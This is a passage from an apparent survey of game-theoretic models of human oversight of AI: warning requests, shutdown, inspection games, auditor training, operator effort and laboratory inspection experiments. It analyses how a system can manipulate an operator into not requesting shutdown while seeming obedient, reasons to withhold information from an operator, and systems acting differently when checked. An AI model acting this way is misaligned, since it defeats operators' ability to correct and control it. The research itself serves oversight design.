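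Suppose the bracket is failing and the robot knows it. Requesting a review lowers the shared payoff by 100, but the review itself carries no penalty. As in Overman and Bayati's game, both sides decide at the same time, so the operator relies on her 30% estimate. A request would therefore incur the penalty without changing her decision. The robot does not ask, and the stack most likely topples.

### Requests as credible warnings

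Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing. When it asks, the operator can infer that the retrieval is worth −840, so she stops it, whatever her initial estimate was.

The robot does not know the operator's values, so it still has to decide whether asking is worthwhile. In Tong's example, there is a 50% chance that she has the values in the table. Otherwise, she never prefers a stop, even with a failing bracket. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she has the values in the table is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The gain from this arrangement, averaged over sound and failing brackets, is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per round.

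An operator who put the risk at 35% would also avoid the accident, even if she did not understand what a request meant. She would stop the robot whenever it asked, and it would ask only about failing brackets. A small difference in her initial estimate therefore determines whether she catches every hazard or none.

A request works as a warning only if the robot is selective. If it asks about every retrieval, a request is no evidence of danger and the operator's estimate stays at 30%. Suppose it asks about every failing bracket and also about a share s of the sound ones. If p is the chance of a failing bracket, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of danger after a request as

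p / (p + (1 − p) × s).

With p at 30%, this stays above 0.34 until s reaches about 84%. The robot has to be more selective in its requests when harm is rarer. If only 5% of brackets were failing, it could ask about at most 10% of the sound ones before its requests stopped persuading the operator. If 1% were failing, the limit would be 2%.

Tong recommends interfaces whose requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. If a coding agent asks before every command, its user has no reason to treat a prompt as a sign of danger. Credibility also requires that the system have no incentive to raise false alarms, which holds in this model because the robot and the operator share all their payoffs.

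### What changes over repeated rounds

The operator can also learn from accidents. In the warehouse example, the type of robot she faces, safe or hazardous, stays the same from round to round. A hazardous robot that goes ahead has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping an item. Neither happens with a sound bracket, so seeing either makes her certain that the robot is hazardous. Otherwise she sees a normal pick, which is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so her estimate of the probability that the robot is hazardous rises from 30% to 46%. Either way, her estimate ends up above the 34% threshold, and she will oversee the next round. Learning this way has an expected cost of 840.

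Learning takes longer when safe and hazardous systems produce similar results. For cases where both can produce the same outcomes, Tong proves that the expected number of rounds before the operator crosses her threshold lies between

D/η and (D + M)/η.

D is the distance from her initial estimate to the threshold, measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of danger to the probability of safety. η is the average amount of evidence per round, and M is the most evidence for danger that one outcome can provide. Suppose that visible incidents follow 10% of hazardous runs and 5% of safe ones, that the operator initially puts the risk at 5%, and that her threshold is still 0.34. The hazard will then go unchecked for an average of between 110 and 144 runs before she becomes suspicious enough to intervene.

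The robot can shorten this by asking even when it expects the operator to ignore the request. Tong assumes that the operator takes account of a request only from the next round onwards. The robot loses 100 and the accident still happens, but afterwards the operator knows about the hazard and, if she has the values in the table, stops every later retrieval. If the next round counts for 90% as much as the current one, asking is better than never asking when the probability that she has those values is above about 0.13. This compares only two fixed strategies, and the best way to combine waiting for evidence with sending warnings remains an open problem.

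### Vigilance and influence

Both games concern when an AI system should consult the operator. *Human Control* instead examines which conditions the operator must meet for a stop mechanism to protect them. It calls an operator *vigilant* if they request a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them on average than stopping. The average depends on the operator's information and on how the AI system actually behaves. A vigilant operator may also make unnecessary requests, so vigilance places no limit on f.

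Vigilance does not guarantee a high h either. If the robot never asks, the warehouse operator is vigilant when she lets every retrieval run, because retrievals are worth 49 on average, yet she stops none of the harmful ones. Whether she is vigilant depends partly on what the robot shows her. If it asks only about failing brackets and she still trusts it, she is no longer vigilant, because the expected value given her evidence is now −840.

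*Human Control* combines vigilance with two other conditions: the AI system must shut down whenever the operator requests it, and shutting it down must not leave the operator below a neutral level of utility. Without the last condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant operator would not shut it down. When all three conditions hold, the operator ends up at or above the neutral level on average. This guarantee is fairly weak, since a warehouse robot that never asked, but would have halted on command, would satisfy it with an average utility of 49.

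The AI system can also change how the operator responds to the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, an operator is as likely to want a shutdown as not. Without manipulation, they request one exactly when they want it. If the system manipulates them first, they sometimes fail to request a shutdown they want.

The system in this example uses *utility indifference*, a kind of compensation for shutting down that Carey also tried. The compensation makes the system plan as if no shutdown request will come. It manipulates the operator because doing so earns more reward on that assumption. It still obeys every request it receives, so a record of the instructions would show perfect obedience. When the manipulated operator wants a shutdown but does not request it, their utility is −4, and their average over all cases is −1/4, which is no better than shutting down. Removing the system's incentive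 to prevent a request does not stop it from suppressing one as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

*Human Control* also proves that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a kind of control. Under this kind of control, an operator whose values change remains at least as well off as if the system had shut down, provided the change does not itself make them less vigilant. Vigilance must be certain for this to hold, because for any possible lapse there are some values under which the operator would be worse off than if the system had shut down. AI advisers that debate a plan, agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans, and tools that detect lying might help, but *Human Control* predicts that existing methods will fall short in some cases.

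### If the operator reasons imperfectly

These results mostly assume an operator who starts with correct probabilities, knows how the AI system behaves and updates by Bayes' rule. Garber and colleagues also study an operator who looks only at their own evidence and ignores the fact that the AI system chose to ask. The main result of the file example still holds for this operator. The user would decide by version number anyway, so the AI system still runs legacy code without asking and the average is still 1.75.

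The guarantee that more information never lowers the payoff does not survive. Consider this table, in which the AI system sees the column and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

An operator who cannot tell row 1 from row 2 approves both, because their average payoff is 1/4. The AI system asks in column A and switches itself off in column B, for an average payoff of 1/2. An operator who can tell the rows apart refuses row 2, which averages −1/2, and the average payoff falls to 1/3. If this operator had understood that a request meant column A, they would have approved row 2 and lost nothing. An AI system that serves this kind of operator therefore has a reason to withhold information from them, even though it shares their interests.

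Even a perfectly rational operator may be unable to find the best joint strategy. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair of strategies can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, which means no known method solves large cases efficiently.

The warehouse result still holds if the operator's initial estimate of the hazard is wrong, provided the robot asks only about failing brackets. A request then makes her certain of the hazard unless she had ruled it out completely. The result can fail if she misunderstands the robot's strategy. If the robot expects her to heed its warnings and she ignores them, each warning costs 100 and the accident still happens.

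When warnings are imperfect, the outcome also depends on how far she revises her estimate. Suppose that 5% of brackets are failing and that the robot asks about every failing bracket and a tenth of the sound ones. If she reasons correctly, a request raises her estimate that the bracket is failing to 34.5%, just enough for her to stop the robot. If she gives the request half its proper weight in log-odds, her estimate rises to only 14% and she lets the retrieval run. Learning from accidents has a similar weakness, because she has to know how often each kind of robot causes them.

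The guarantee in *Human Control* fails whenever false beliefs lead an operator to allow something they should have stopped. Such an operator does not count as vigilant, even if they were watching closely and made an honest mistake. Only an operator who always requests a shutdown is sure to be vigilant whatever they believe, and that operator gets no benefit from the AI system.

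## Models of operators with costs and interests of their own

Unlike the warehouse operator, whose reviews took no effort and whose robot shared her objective, a strategic operator must spend effort on each check, and the system may gain from what the operator is trying to prevent. The standard model of this conflict is the inspection game. Game theorists first used it in the 1960s to plan checks on arms-control treaties, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces its spread to tax audits, customs patrols and policing.

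### The inspection game

One player decides whether to break a rule while a checker decides whether to inspect. Breaking the rule brings a gain g, and a violator who is caught loses p. (Here p is a penalty, no longer the probability of harm.) An inspection costs the checker k and always detects a violation, and a catch earns r. The penalty exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost. With k = 1, r = 5, g = 1 and p = 4, the payoffs are as follows, with the checker's second:

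| | Checker inspects | Checker does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Other player breaks the rule | −3, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Other player keeps the rule | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell of the payoff matrix, one player would do better by switching. If the inspector doesn't inspect, the other player does better by breaking the rule. Inspecting then becomes worthwhile, which makes it better to keep the rule, and when the rule is kept, the inspector does better not to inspect. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore mixed. A player randomises only when both options have the same expected payoff, so each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent.

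If violations occur at rate x, the checker earns xr − k on average by inspecting and 0 by not inspecting, so the checker is indifferent when x = k/r. If inspections occur at rate y, the other player earns g − yp on average by breaking the rule and 0 by keeping it, so that player is indifferent when y = g/p. In the example, 20% of actions are violations and the checker inspects 25% of actions.

If the penalty rises to 10, a violation at the old inspection rate would lose 1.5 on average, so violations stop. The checker then finds nothing and loses 1 per inspection, so it inspects less often. Once the inspection rate falls below 10%, violations gain on average and start again. In the new equilibrium, the checker inspects 10% of actions, and the violation rate is still 20% because it depends only on k and r, which have not changed.

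An inspection here always detects a violation if there is one, so the catch rate h equals the inspection rate. The harsher penalty lowers h from 25% to 10%, and uncaught violations rise from 15% to 18% of all actions. Halving the cost of an inspection would work much better, because it would halve the violation rate and leave h at 25%. At an approval prompt, making the command easier to read lowers k. Someone who would lose their own work has a higher r than a contractor with nothing at stake.

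The result depends on who benefits from the penalty. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector collects the fine and also loses whatever an uncaught violator gains. With an inspection cost of 1, a gain of 1, a fine of 4 and perfect detection, violations and inspections each occur 20% of the time. A fine of 9 lowers both rates to 10%. Human operators rarely collect anything when an AI system is penalised, but an employer could create a similar incentive by paying them more for catching more serious violations.

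Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, model players who imitate more successful peers instead of acting with perfect rationality. In very large populations, violations and inspections then rise and fall in endless cycles, with violations averaging exactly k/r and inspections exactly g/p. Harsh penalties can make the swings very large, and in one example nearly everyone breaks the rule at the peak.

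In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one option in each group. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors and found that crime usually died out when the penalty was either very high or barely above the gain from crime, and died out least often when the penalty was in between. Penalties therefore do affect crime in this model, but the result relies on two assumptions that fit an AI system and its operator poorly. The first is that an option that has died out never returns. The second is that a very large penalty makes inspectors slow to stop inspecting, because the model scales every switching probability by the largest payoff difference in the game.

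### When the other side is a trained system

An AI system does not pay fines, so the argument holds only if something else makes its violation rate respond to inspections and penalties. Reinforcement learning can do this, because it makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "incentivized" only in this sense, without assuming that it reasons about rewards. If developers audit outputs during training and subtract reward for each violation they find, p is the amount subtracted and y is the share of outputs audited.

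Once training ends, the system usually stops adapting. If it breaks the rule at a fixed rate whatever the operator does, an operator with k = 1 and r = 5 should never inspect when that rate is 15% and always inspect when it is 25%. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who applied the inspection game to crime, called treating a strategic opponent as part of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Treating the system this way is not a fallacy if it cannot adapt. The strategic problem returns if the developer retrains the system on records of its use, or if the system can tell when someone is checking and behaves differently.

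The argument also depends on the checker being free to audit less. If the developers fix the audit rate in advance at 26%, then with p = 4 every violation loses reward on average, so training should push violations towards zero. With p = 10, an audit rate of 11% is enough, so a harsher penalty reduces the auditing needed for deterrence. It is hard to keep up the audits once they find almost nothing, though this is easier for a training program than for a person.

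### A solver and an auditor that learn together

Agarwal and colleagues study what happens if the checker adapts too. One model, the solver, produces answers, and another, the auditor, decides which answers to challenge. The solver gets some extra benefit from a bad answer, for example because people reward answers that merely sound right. The auditor's rewards resemble k and r, with one addition: it loses an amount w whenever it audits a good answer. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers is

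(k + w) / (r + w).

With w = 0, this is k/r, or 20% in the running example. It rises to 33% with w = 1 and 60% with w = 5. An auditor that loses more by challenging good answers needs a higher share of bad ones for an audit to be worthwhile. The same should hold for an employee whose manager complains about needless interruptions, provided the system adapts to how often the employee checks.

The audit rate needed to deter the solver is still g/p if the audits are accurate. If they penalise a share h of bad answers and a share f of good ones, the rate becomes g / ((h − f)p), because a penalty deters only to the extent that it falls more often on bad answers than on good ones. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the auditor has to check 36% of answers instead of 25%.

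In this noisy version, the auditor earns its reward for every adverse verdict, even a mistaken one. A large enough reward then makes it audit everything, even though the solver gives only good answers. If 10% of verdicts on good answers are wrong, an audit costs 1, and there is no other charge, this happens once the reward exceeds 10. The developers get good behaviour, but they pay for an audit of every answer.

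Developers want good answers and few audits. No fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from bad answers, because without audits it would start producing them. Learning also does not reliably converge to the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards over time. Because models adjust gradually, a controller that keeps altering the rewards might hold the models near the desired behaviour even though it is not an equilibrium.

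They tested this with two copies of a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. A controller repeatedly chose among eight reward schemes based on how well each had recently worked. The share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, whereas it ended at about 60% with either of two fixed schemes. The share fell mostly because the solver abstained on hard problems. It chose when to abstain well. When the researchers forced it to answer those problems, it failed 86% of the time, compared with 58% over all problems. But each method had only one training run, and on a separate set of 400 problems the solver abstained so often that it solved fewer than one trained with a simple fixed reward.

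Under one of the fixed schemes, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time when checked partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of correct programs, which left the auditor too little to gain from testing. That can only be part of the explanation, since the solver was still submitting wrong programs in about 60% of samples on held-out problems at the end of training. The scheme gave the auditor a reward of 1 for a catch but deducted 1 for a false alarm and 2 for a malformed test, and it never penalised silence.

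People do not learn by small updates to a reward function, so the 60% and 99.7% figures are a poor guide to human operators. An employer could also hardly change operators' pay scheme every few rounds. But the incentives are comparable, because an operator who is blamed for wrongly stopping an action but never for wrongly allowing one has a similar reason to stay silent. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a remedy that would work with people. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the others, and each miss the judge finds counts against the auditor. For human operators, a colleague could recheck a random sample of approvals.

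### When the operator and the system share most of their aims

The Oversight Game, by Overman and Bayati, treats oversight mainly as a coordination problem. The folder game in the first section took its choices from this game, where acting alone is called *playing* and checking is called *overseeing*. At each step, an agent already fixed by training proposes an action, and a control layer around it plays or asks. If the control layer asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it, or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action runs.

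The main results assume that this is a *potential game*. In such a game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a single function that is the same for both players. The inspection game cannot be a potential game, because each switch in the cycle through its four cells benefits the player who makes it, by 1, 4, 3 and 1 in the first example. The function would have to increase at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

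The folder game is a potential game. When the system acts alone and the operator trusts it, the system loses 1 by switching to asking. The operator then gains 2 by switching to checking. If the system goes back to acting alone, it loses 3, and the operator then gains 2 by going back to trusting it. These changes add up to zero, as they must in a potential game.

Overman and Bayati's first theorem also requires the *ask-burden* condition. The human's payoff is the shared function plus a remainder that depends only on what the system does, and this remainder must be no larger when the system asks than when it plays. Being asked therefore can't give the human a benefit that is not included in the shared function.

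If both conditions hold and the system gains by switching from asking to acting alone, the switch does not make the operator worse off. The folder game shows why the ask-burden condition is needed. Asking there lowers only the system's payoff, which breaks the condition. If the operator checks 20% of the time, the system averages 4.8 by asking and 5 by acting alone. It therefore stops asking, and the operator's average falls from 5.4 to 4.6. If each request also lowered the operator's payoff by 1, the condition would hold, and the same switch would raise the operator's average from 4.4 to 4.6.

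The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the system and the human the same reward. The theorem is then trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. If the rewards are identical except for private differences of at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This bound can be weak. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is 40, while the penalty for an unsafe action in one of the paper's tests is only 50.

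Another theorem covers players who share a reward that subtracts a large amount for each unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. If some pair of strategies avoids all unsafe actions, then one such pair does so with the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it by a change that keeps the system safe. The players can therefore keep the system safe with no more oversight than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. As in the folder game, the system can keep playing and the human can keep trusting, because if preventing harm takes both a request and oversight, neither player gains by switching alone, however large the penalty for harm.

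In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the players found the safe outcome. The main test used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky situations for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one task, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one playing the system and the other the human, learned separately on 114 of the tasks. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

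| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| System asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

On the 30 held-out test tasks, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. Training directly rewarded the language model in the human role for overseeing at the right moments, so it had none of a person's reasons to neglect a check. Overseeing a request also always led to a safe next step, so the experiment tests whether two learners can coordinate, but not whether a person would judge the requests well. Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

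### Why a better machine can reduce effort

The players in these games either check or do not, but economists have also modelled how hard a person tries when a machine shares the work. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an organisation choosing a project. The organisation's favourite is worth 1 to it and β to its employee, while the employee's favourite is worth 1 to the employee and α to the organisation. Choosing a project blindly would be worse than choosing none. If the employee makes an effort of e, they identify the projects with probability e, while an AI system can identify them with probability E without effort.

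If the AI system has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when it fails. If the employee has the final say, they choose their own favourite when they can identify it and otherwise accept the AI system's choice. Suppose the effort costs the employee e²/2. They then choose an effort of 1 − E if the AI system decides and 1 − βE if they decide themselves. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the results are as follows:

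| AI success rate E | Effort if AI decides | Effort if employee decides | Value to organisation if AI decides | Value to organisation if employee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A better AI system reduces the employee's effort in both arrangements, and more so if the AI system decides. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. In this example, the organisation is better off without an AI system unless it succeeds at least 89% of the time. The example exaggerates the loss somewhat, because an employee without an AI system makes the maximum effort and never fails. If effort responded less strongly to the quality of the AI system, the organisation would always want a better one.

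The employee should have the final say here unless E is above 0.875. The paper gives a simpler rule, that the AI system should always decide when effort has this quadratic cost. That rule relies on an inverted ratio of efforts and does not follow from the paper's payoffs.

Besides leaving the decision to the employee, Athey and colleagues describe two stranger ways to restore effort. The organisation can deliberately use a less reliable AI system, or one biased towards choices the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid the system's errors or those choices. Both might be worthwhile in a business where the worst outcome is a poor project. They are much less attractive when a missed error could be catastrophic, because the operator would have to catch more errors just to keep the overall risk the same.

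People may also accept advice from a machine they know is less accurate than they are, because thinking takes effort. In the model of *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person who could solve a problem accepts the machine's answer whenever their advantage in accuracy is no greater than the effort of thinking divided by the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose a person is right 90% of the time and the machine 80%, a right answer earns 5, a wrong one loses 5, and the effort of thinking counts as 2. The person's advantage is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 2/10 = 0.2, so they accept the machine's answer. If the payoffs were three times as large, the threshold would fall to about 0.07 and they would think for themselves.

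*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) finds a similar effect in simulations where control can pass back and forth between a human and an AI system. When human control was more expensive, humans held it for less time and more incidents occurred. Higher handover fees also led to fewer handovers. In runs that began under human control, raising the fee fourfold cut the average number of handovers from 1.9 to 0.7.

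### Incentives that restore effort

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds on a result by Bastani and Cachon to show why solving the problem by paying workers for accuracy becomes harder as the AI system improves. A worker checks AI outputs and corrects each error with probability e, at an effort cost of e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct final output, the worker does best by setting e to R times the AI system's error rate. To have half the errors corrected, the employer must pay 5 per correct output when the AI system gets 10% of outputs wrong, 50 when it gets 1% wrong, and 500 when it gets 0.1% wrong. Most of this money goes to outputs that were already correct before the worker checked them.

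Checking only a random sample of outputs does not help, because the worker's effort still matters only when the AI system has made an error. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment grows without limit under any scheme that depends only on whether final outputs are correct and never pays less for better results. The theorem does not cover a bounty for each genuine error the worker corrects. In the example, a bounty of 0.5 divided by the error rate would produce an effort of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.25 per output. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a single bounty would be 500, and someone would have to determine which corrections were genuine.

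Yin and colleagues instead propose that the employer plant errors in a small share of the AI outputs and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the worker's best effort is again 0.5 and the employer pays an average of 0.25 per output, however rare real errors become. This works only if the worker cannot tell planted errors from real ones. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced a permission prompt with a dangerous command, but its aim was to measure h rather than to pay for it.

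Planted errors need a further safeguard at an approval prompt. Yin and colleagues' worker has to supply the correct output, which takes effort, but an operator who can only allow or refuse would earn every bonus by refusing everything. *When Thinking Pays Off* proposes a bonus for deciding independently, but this can also pay people to overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are. A scheme for operators therefore has to penalise false stops as well as reward catches. But if the penalty is too large, the operator has the same reason as Agarwal and colleagues' auditor to let everything through.

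## Laboratory games that test the equilibrium predictions

In the equilibrium of the inspection game, raising the penalty for a violation makes checkers inspect less often and leaves violations as common as before. Both predictions assume that players work out each other's incentives exactly. Several experimenters have paid people to play the game, and the results support the first prediction only in part and contradict the second.

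### Theft and inspection for money

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran the game with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, and each then played 30 rounds as either a citizen or an inspector. Each round randomly matched two citizens with two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, and each inspector could check one of the citizens.

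A theft gained the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. Halfway through the session, the penalty for a thief who was caught rose from 6 points to 25 in experiment 1 and fell from 25 to 6 in experiment 2.

The equilibrium rates are k/r for thefts and g/p for inspections, so thefts should occur 50% of the time under both penalties, while inspections should drop from 83% to 20% under the heavier penalty. The observed figures below are ranges containing the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

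| | Predicted | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts, penalty 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Thefts, penalty 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspections, penalty 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspections, penalty 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often under the heavier penalty, by about 10 to 17 percentage points rather than the predicted 63. The theft rate was about 20 points lower, although the equilibrium predicted no change. Both effects were statistically significant.

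The difference matters most for undetected thefts. In equilibrium, the heavier penalty would raise these from 8% of all opportunities to 40%, because inspectors would nearly stop checking. The midpoints of the observed ranges imply a slight fall, from about 28% to 25%. The heavier penalty made inspectors less watchful, as the theory predicts, but not enough to increase undetected thefts.

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports the same pattern, with the same design and number of participants, so the two papers probably describe one set of data and are not independent evidence. It adds that people learned only slowly how their opponents behaved. Fifteen rounds at each penalty may therefore have been too few to reach an equilibrium, and longer play might come closer to the prediction.

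Conditions in the laboratory were also easier than those at an approval prompt. The payoffs were fixed, and after every round inspectors learned what their citizen had done, even if they had not checked. An operator who approves a command without reading it may never find out that it was harmful. The stakes were also small. Citizens started with about €22 on average and lost about €16 of it to theft, while inspectors' earnings stayed at around €4.50, plus €5 for attending. People who could lose their own work or their job might calculate more carefully, or they might check everything.

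### Paying the inspector more

The theory also predicts that raising the inspector's reward, r, will reduce the violation rate, k/r, and leave the inspection rate at g/p. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 people, again divided into citizens who could steal and inspectors who could check them. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced crime, as predicted, but also increased inspections.

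In both sets of experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponent's. This is encouraging for an employer who wants to pay operators for catching violations. Rauhut's inspectors checked more, although the equilibrium predicts that such pay would not increase checking.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. The standard theory predicts that fines deter violations, which seems to contradict the result that penalties have no effect. The two are consistent if the authority that inspects also pays the bonuses and collects the fines, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version of the game, because a fine then increases the authority's reward for catching a violation.

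A bonus for good behaviour has the opposite effect, because the inspector loses money by checking someone who has kept the rule, much as Agarwal and colleagues' auditor loses reward by challenging good answers. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, as the theory predicts, but the simpler idea that people avoid what is punished predicts the same result. Rauhut and Junker's design separates the two explanations because their inspectors did not collect the penalty.

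### Quantal response equilibrium

The noisily rational operator from the off-switch game makes errors that become rarer as the stakes grow. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended this idea to games in which every player makes such errors and expects the others to make them too. In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), each player responds noisily to the others' choice probabilities, and all these probabilities are mutually consistent.

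With the logistic curve, the violation rate x and the inspection rate y in the inspection game must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(g − yp)))

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(xr − k))).

The expression g − yp is the average gain from breaking the rule, and xr − k is the average gain from inspecting. The response sensitivity λ is the reciprocal of the noise parameter β. At λ = 0, players ignore their payoffs and choose each option half the time. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the Nash equilibrium.

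With k = 1, r = 5, g = 1, λ = 1 and a penalty of 4, the solution is x = 23.6% and y = 54.4%. As a check, when 23.6% of actions are violations, an inspection gains 5 × 0.236 − 1 = 0.18 on average, which the curve converts into an inspection rate of 54.4%. At that rate, a violation loses 4 × 0.544 − 1 = 1.18 on average, which the curve converts back into a violation rate of 23.6%. Raising the penalty to 10 gives x = 7.6% and y = 35.0%.

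| Sensitivity λ | Violations, penalty 4 | Inspections, penalty 4 | Violations, penalty 10 | Inspections, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 24% | 54% | 8% | 35% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 13% | 14% |
| no upper limit (Nash) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

At λ = 1, the heavier penalty cuts violations by two thirds because the average penalty per violation, yp, rises from 2.2 to 3.5. In the Nash equilibrium, inspectors check less often until yp again equals the gain of 1, so breaking the rule is as attractive as before. Inspectors who respond only roughly to their payoffs do not cut back that far. Uncaught violations fall from 11% of actions to 5% at λ = 1, whereas in the Nash equilibrium they rise from 15% to 18%.

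A heavier penalty reduces violations at every positive, finite sensitivity. Suppose it did not. Inspecting would then be at least as worthwhile as before, so inspections would not fall. But a heavier penalty with the same or a higher inspection rate makes breaking the rule less attractive, so violations would fall, which contradicts the assumption. Since violations do fall, inspecting becomes less worthwhile and inspections fall too, as they did in Leipzig. Similar reasoning shows that a higher reward for inspectors reduces violations and increases inspections, as Rauhut found in 2015.

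The table also shows that deterrence depends on the errors. At λ = 5, the heavier penalty reduces violations by only about 4 percentage points. More capable or experienced inspectors could therefore make a penalty less effective, because they would notice sooner that few violations were left to find.

### Errors that vanish and errors that remain

The economist Reinhard Selten had earlier built mistakes into a concept called *trembling-hand perfection*. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player has at least a tiny chance of choosing each action by accident, as those chances shrink to zero. This rules out equilibria that depend on the other player never making a mistake.

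Suppose asking and checking were free in the folder game, so that both players get 9 if the system asks and the operator checks, and 5 otherwise. It is still a Nash equilibrium for the system to act without asking and the operator to trust it, since neither gains by switching alone. But this equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect, because the system does better by asking if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the operator checks by accident.

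*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes the errors in a QRE as random elements "not removed in some limit". These errors also depend on the payoffs, whereas trembles need not. Trembling-hand perfection cannot explain the Leipzig results, because the mixed equilibrium of the inspection game uses every action and is therefore perfect, yet its violation rate is k/r whatever the penalty.

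### Can any behaviour contradict the theory?

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) usually fits experimental data better than Nash equilibrium does, but this may be weak evidence for QRE. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok, 2008) showed that QRE can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game unless researchers restrict the errors enough.

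The inspection game shows why. Suppose that with a penalty of 4 we observe 90% violations and 90% inspections. Each violation then loses 2.6 on average, so this behaviour looks absurd. But suppose that nine times in ten the citizen's error adds 3 points to the payoff from breaking the rule, and the rest of the time it subtracts 27. These errors average zero, and they make the citizen break the rule 90% of the time. If similar errors affect the inspector's payoff from inspecting, the inspector checks 90% of the time as well. The theory now fits the data perfectly, but only because we chose the errors to make it fit.

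Goeree and colleagues respond by restricting how players' choices can depend on payoffs. In a *regular* QRE, a player chooses a better option more often than a worse one, and chooses an option more often when its payoff rises. The shape of the response curve can otherwise vary, including between players. These restrictions rule out the absurd example, in which the citizen usually picks the worse option.

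In the example with a penalty of 4, these restrictions exclude four fifths of all possible pairs of rates. Inspections can exceed 50% only if violations exceed 20%, and violations can exceed 50% only if inspections are below 25%.

The same reasoning applies to Rauhut and Junker's payoffs. Under the light penalty, a regular QRE requires a theft rate above 50% and an inspection rate between 50% and 83%. Under the heavy penalty, it requires a theft rate below 50% and an inspection rate between 20% and 50%. Each region covers about a sixth of the possible pairs of rates. The midpoints of the observed ranges fall inside the correct region in all four cases, though one only barely does.

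The logistic version with one sensitivity for everybody fits the data less well. At a sensitivity of 0.1 per point, it predicts 55% thefts and 51% inspections under the light penalty, and 34% and 46% under the heavy one. Three of these four numbers lie within the ranges from experiment 1. But no single sensitivity can produce more than about 63% thefts under the light penalty, and in experiment 2 the middle half of the averages ran from 64% to 72%. The data therefore support the general idea of payoff-sensitive errors better than the logistic formula, which is its most popular form.

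Rauhut and Junker simulated two kinds of imperfect player to find where errors arise. One misjudged how often opponents stole or inspected, but chose correctly given that estimate. The other had noise in the whole decision. Simulated players with no noise matched the Nash rates on average, though with large swings. Only noise in the whole decision reproduced the human results, and it did so when it had about the same weight as the payoffs. This model is close to a QRE with a different error distribution, except that the simulated players learned their opponents' rates from experience. They compared the simulations with the observed ranges rather than fitting them statistically, and acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

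Ishikawa and Fontanari's explanation of deterrence, in which one option dies out in a small population, does not explain the Leipzig results. The heavier penalty reduced theft there even though neither theft nor honesty came close to dying out.

### A direct test

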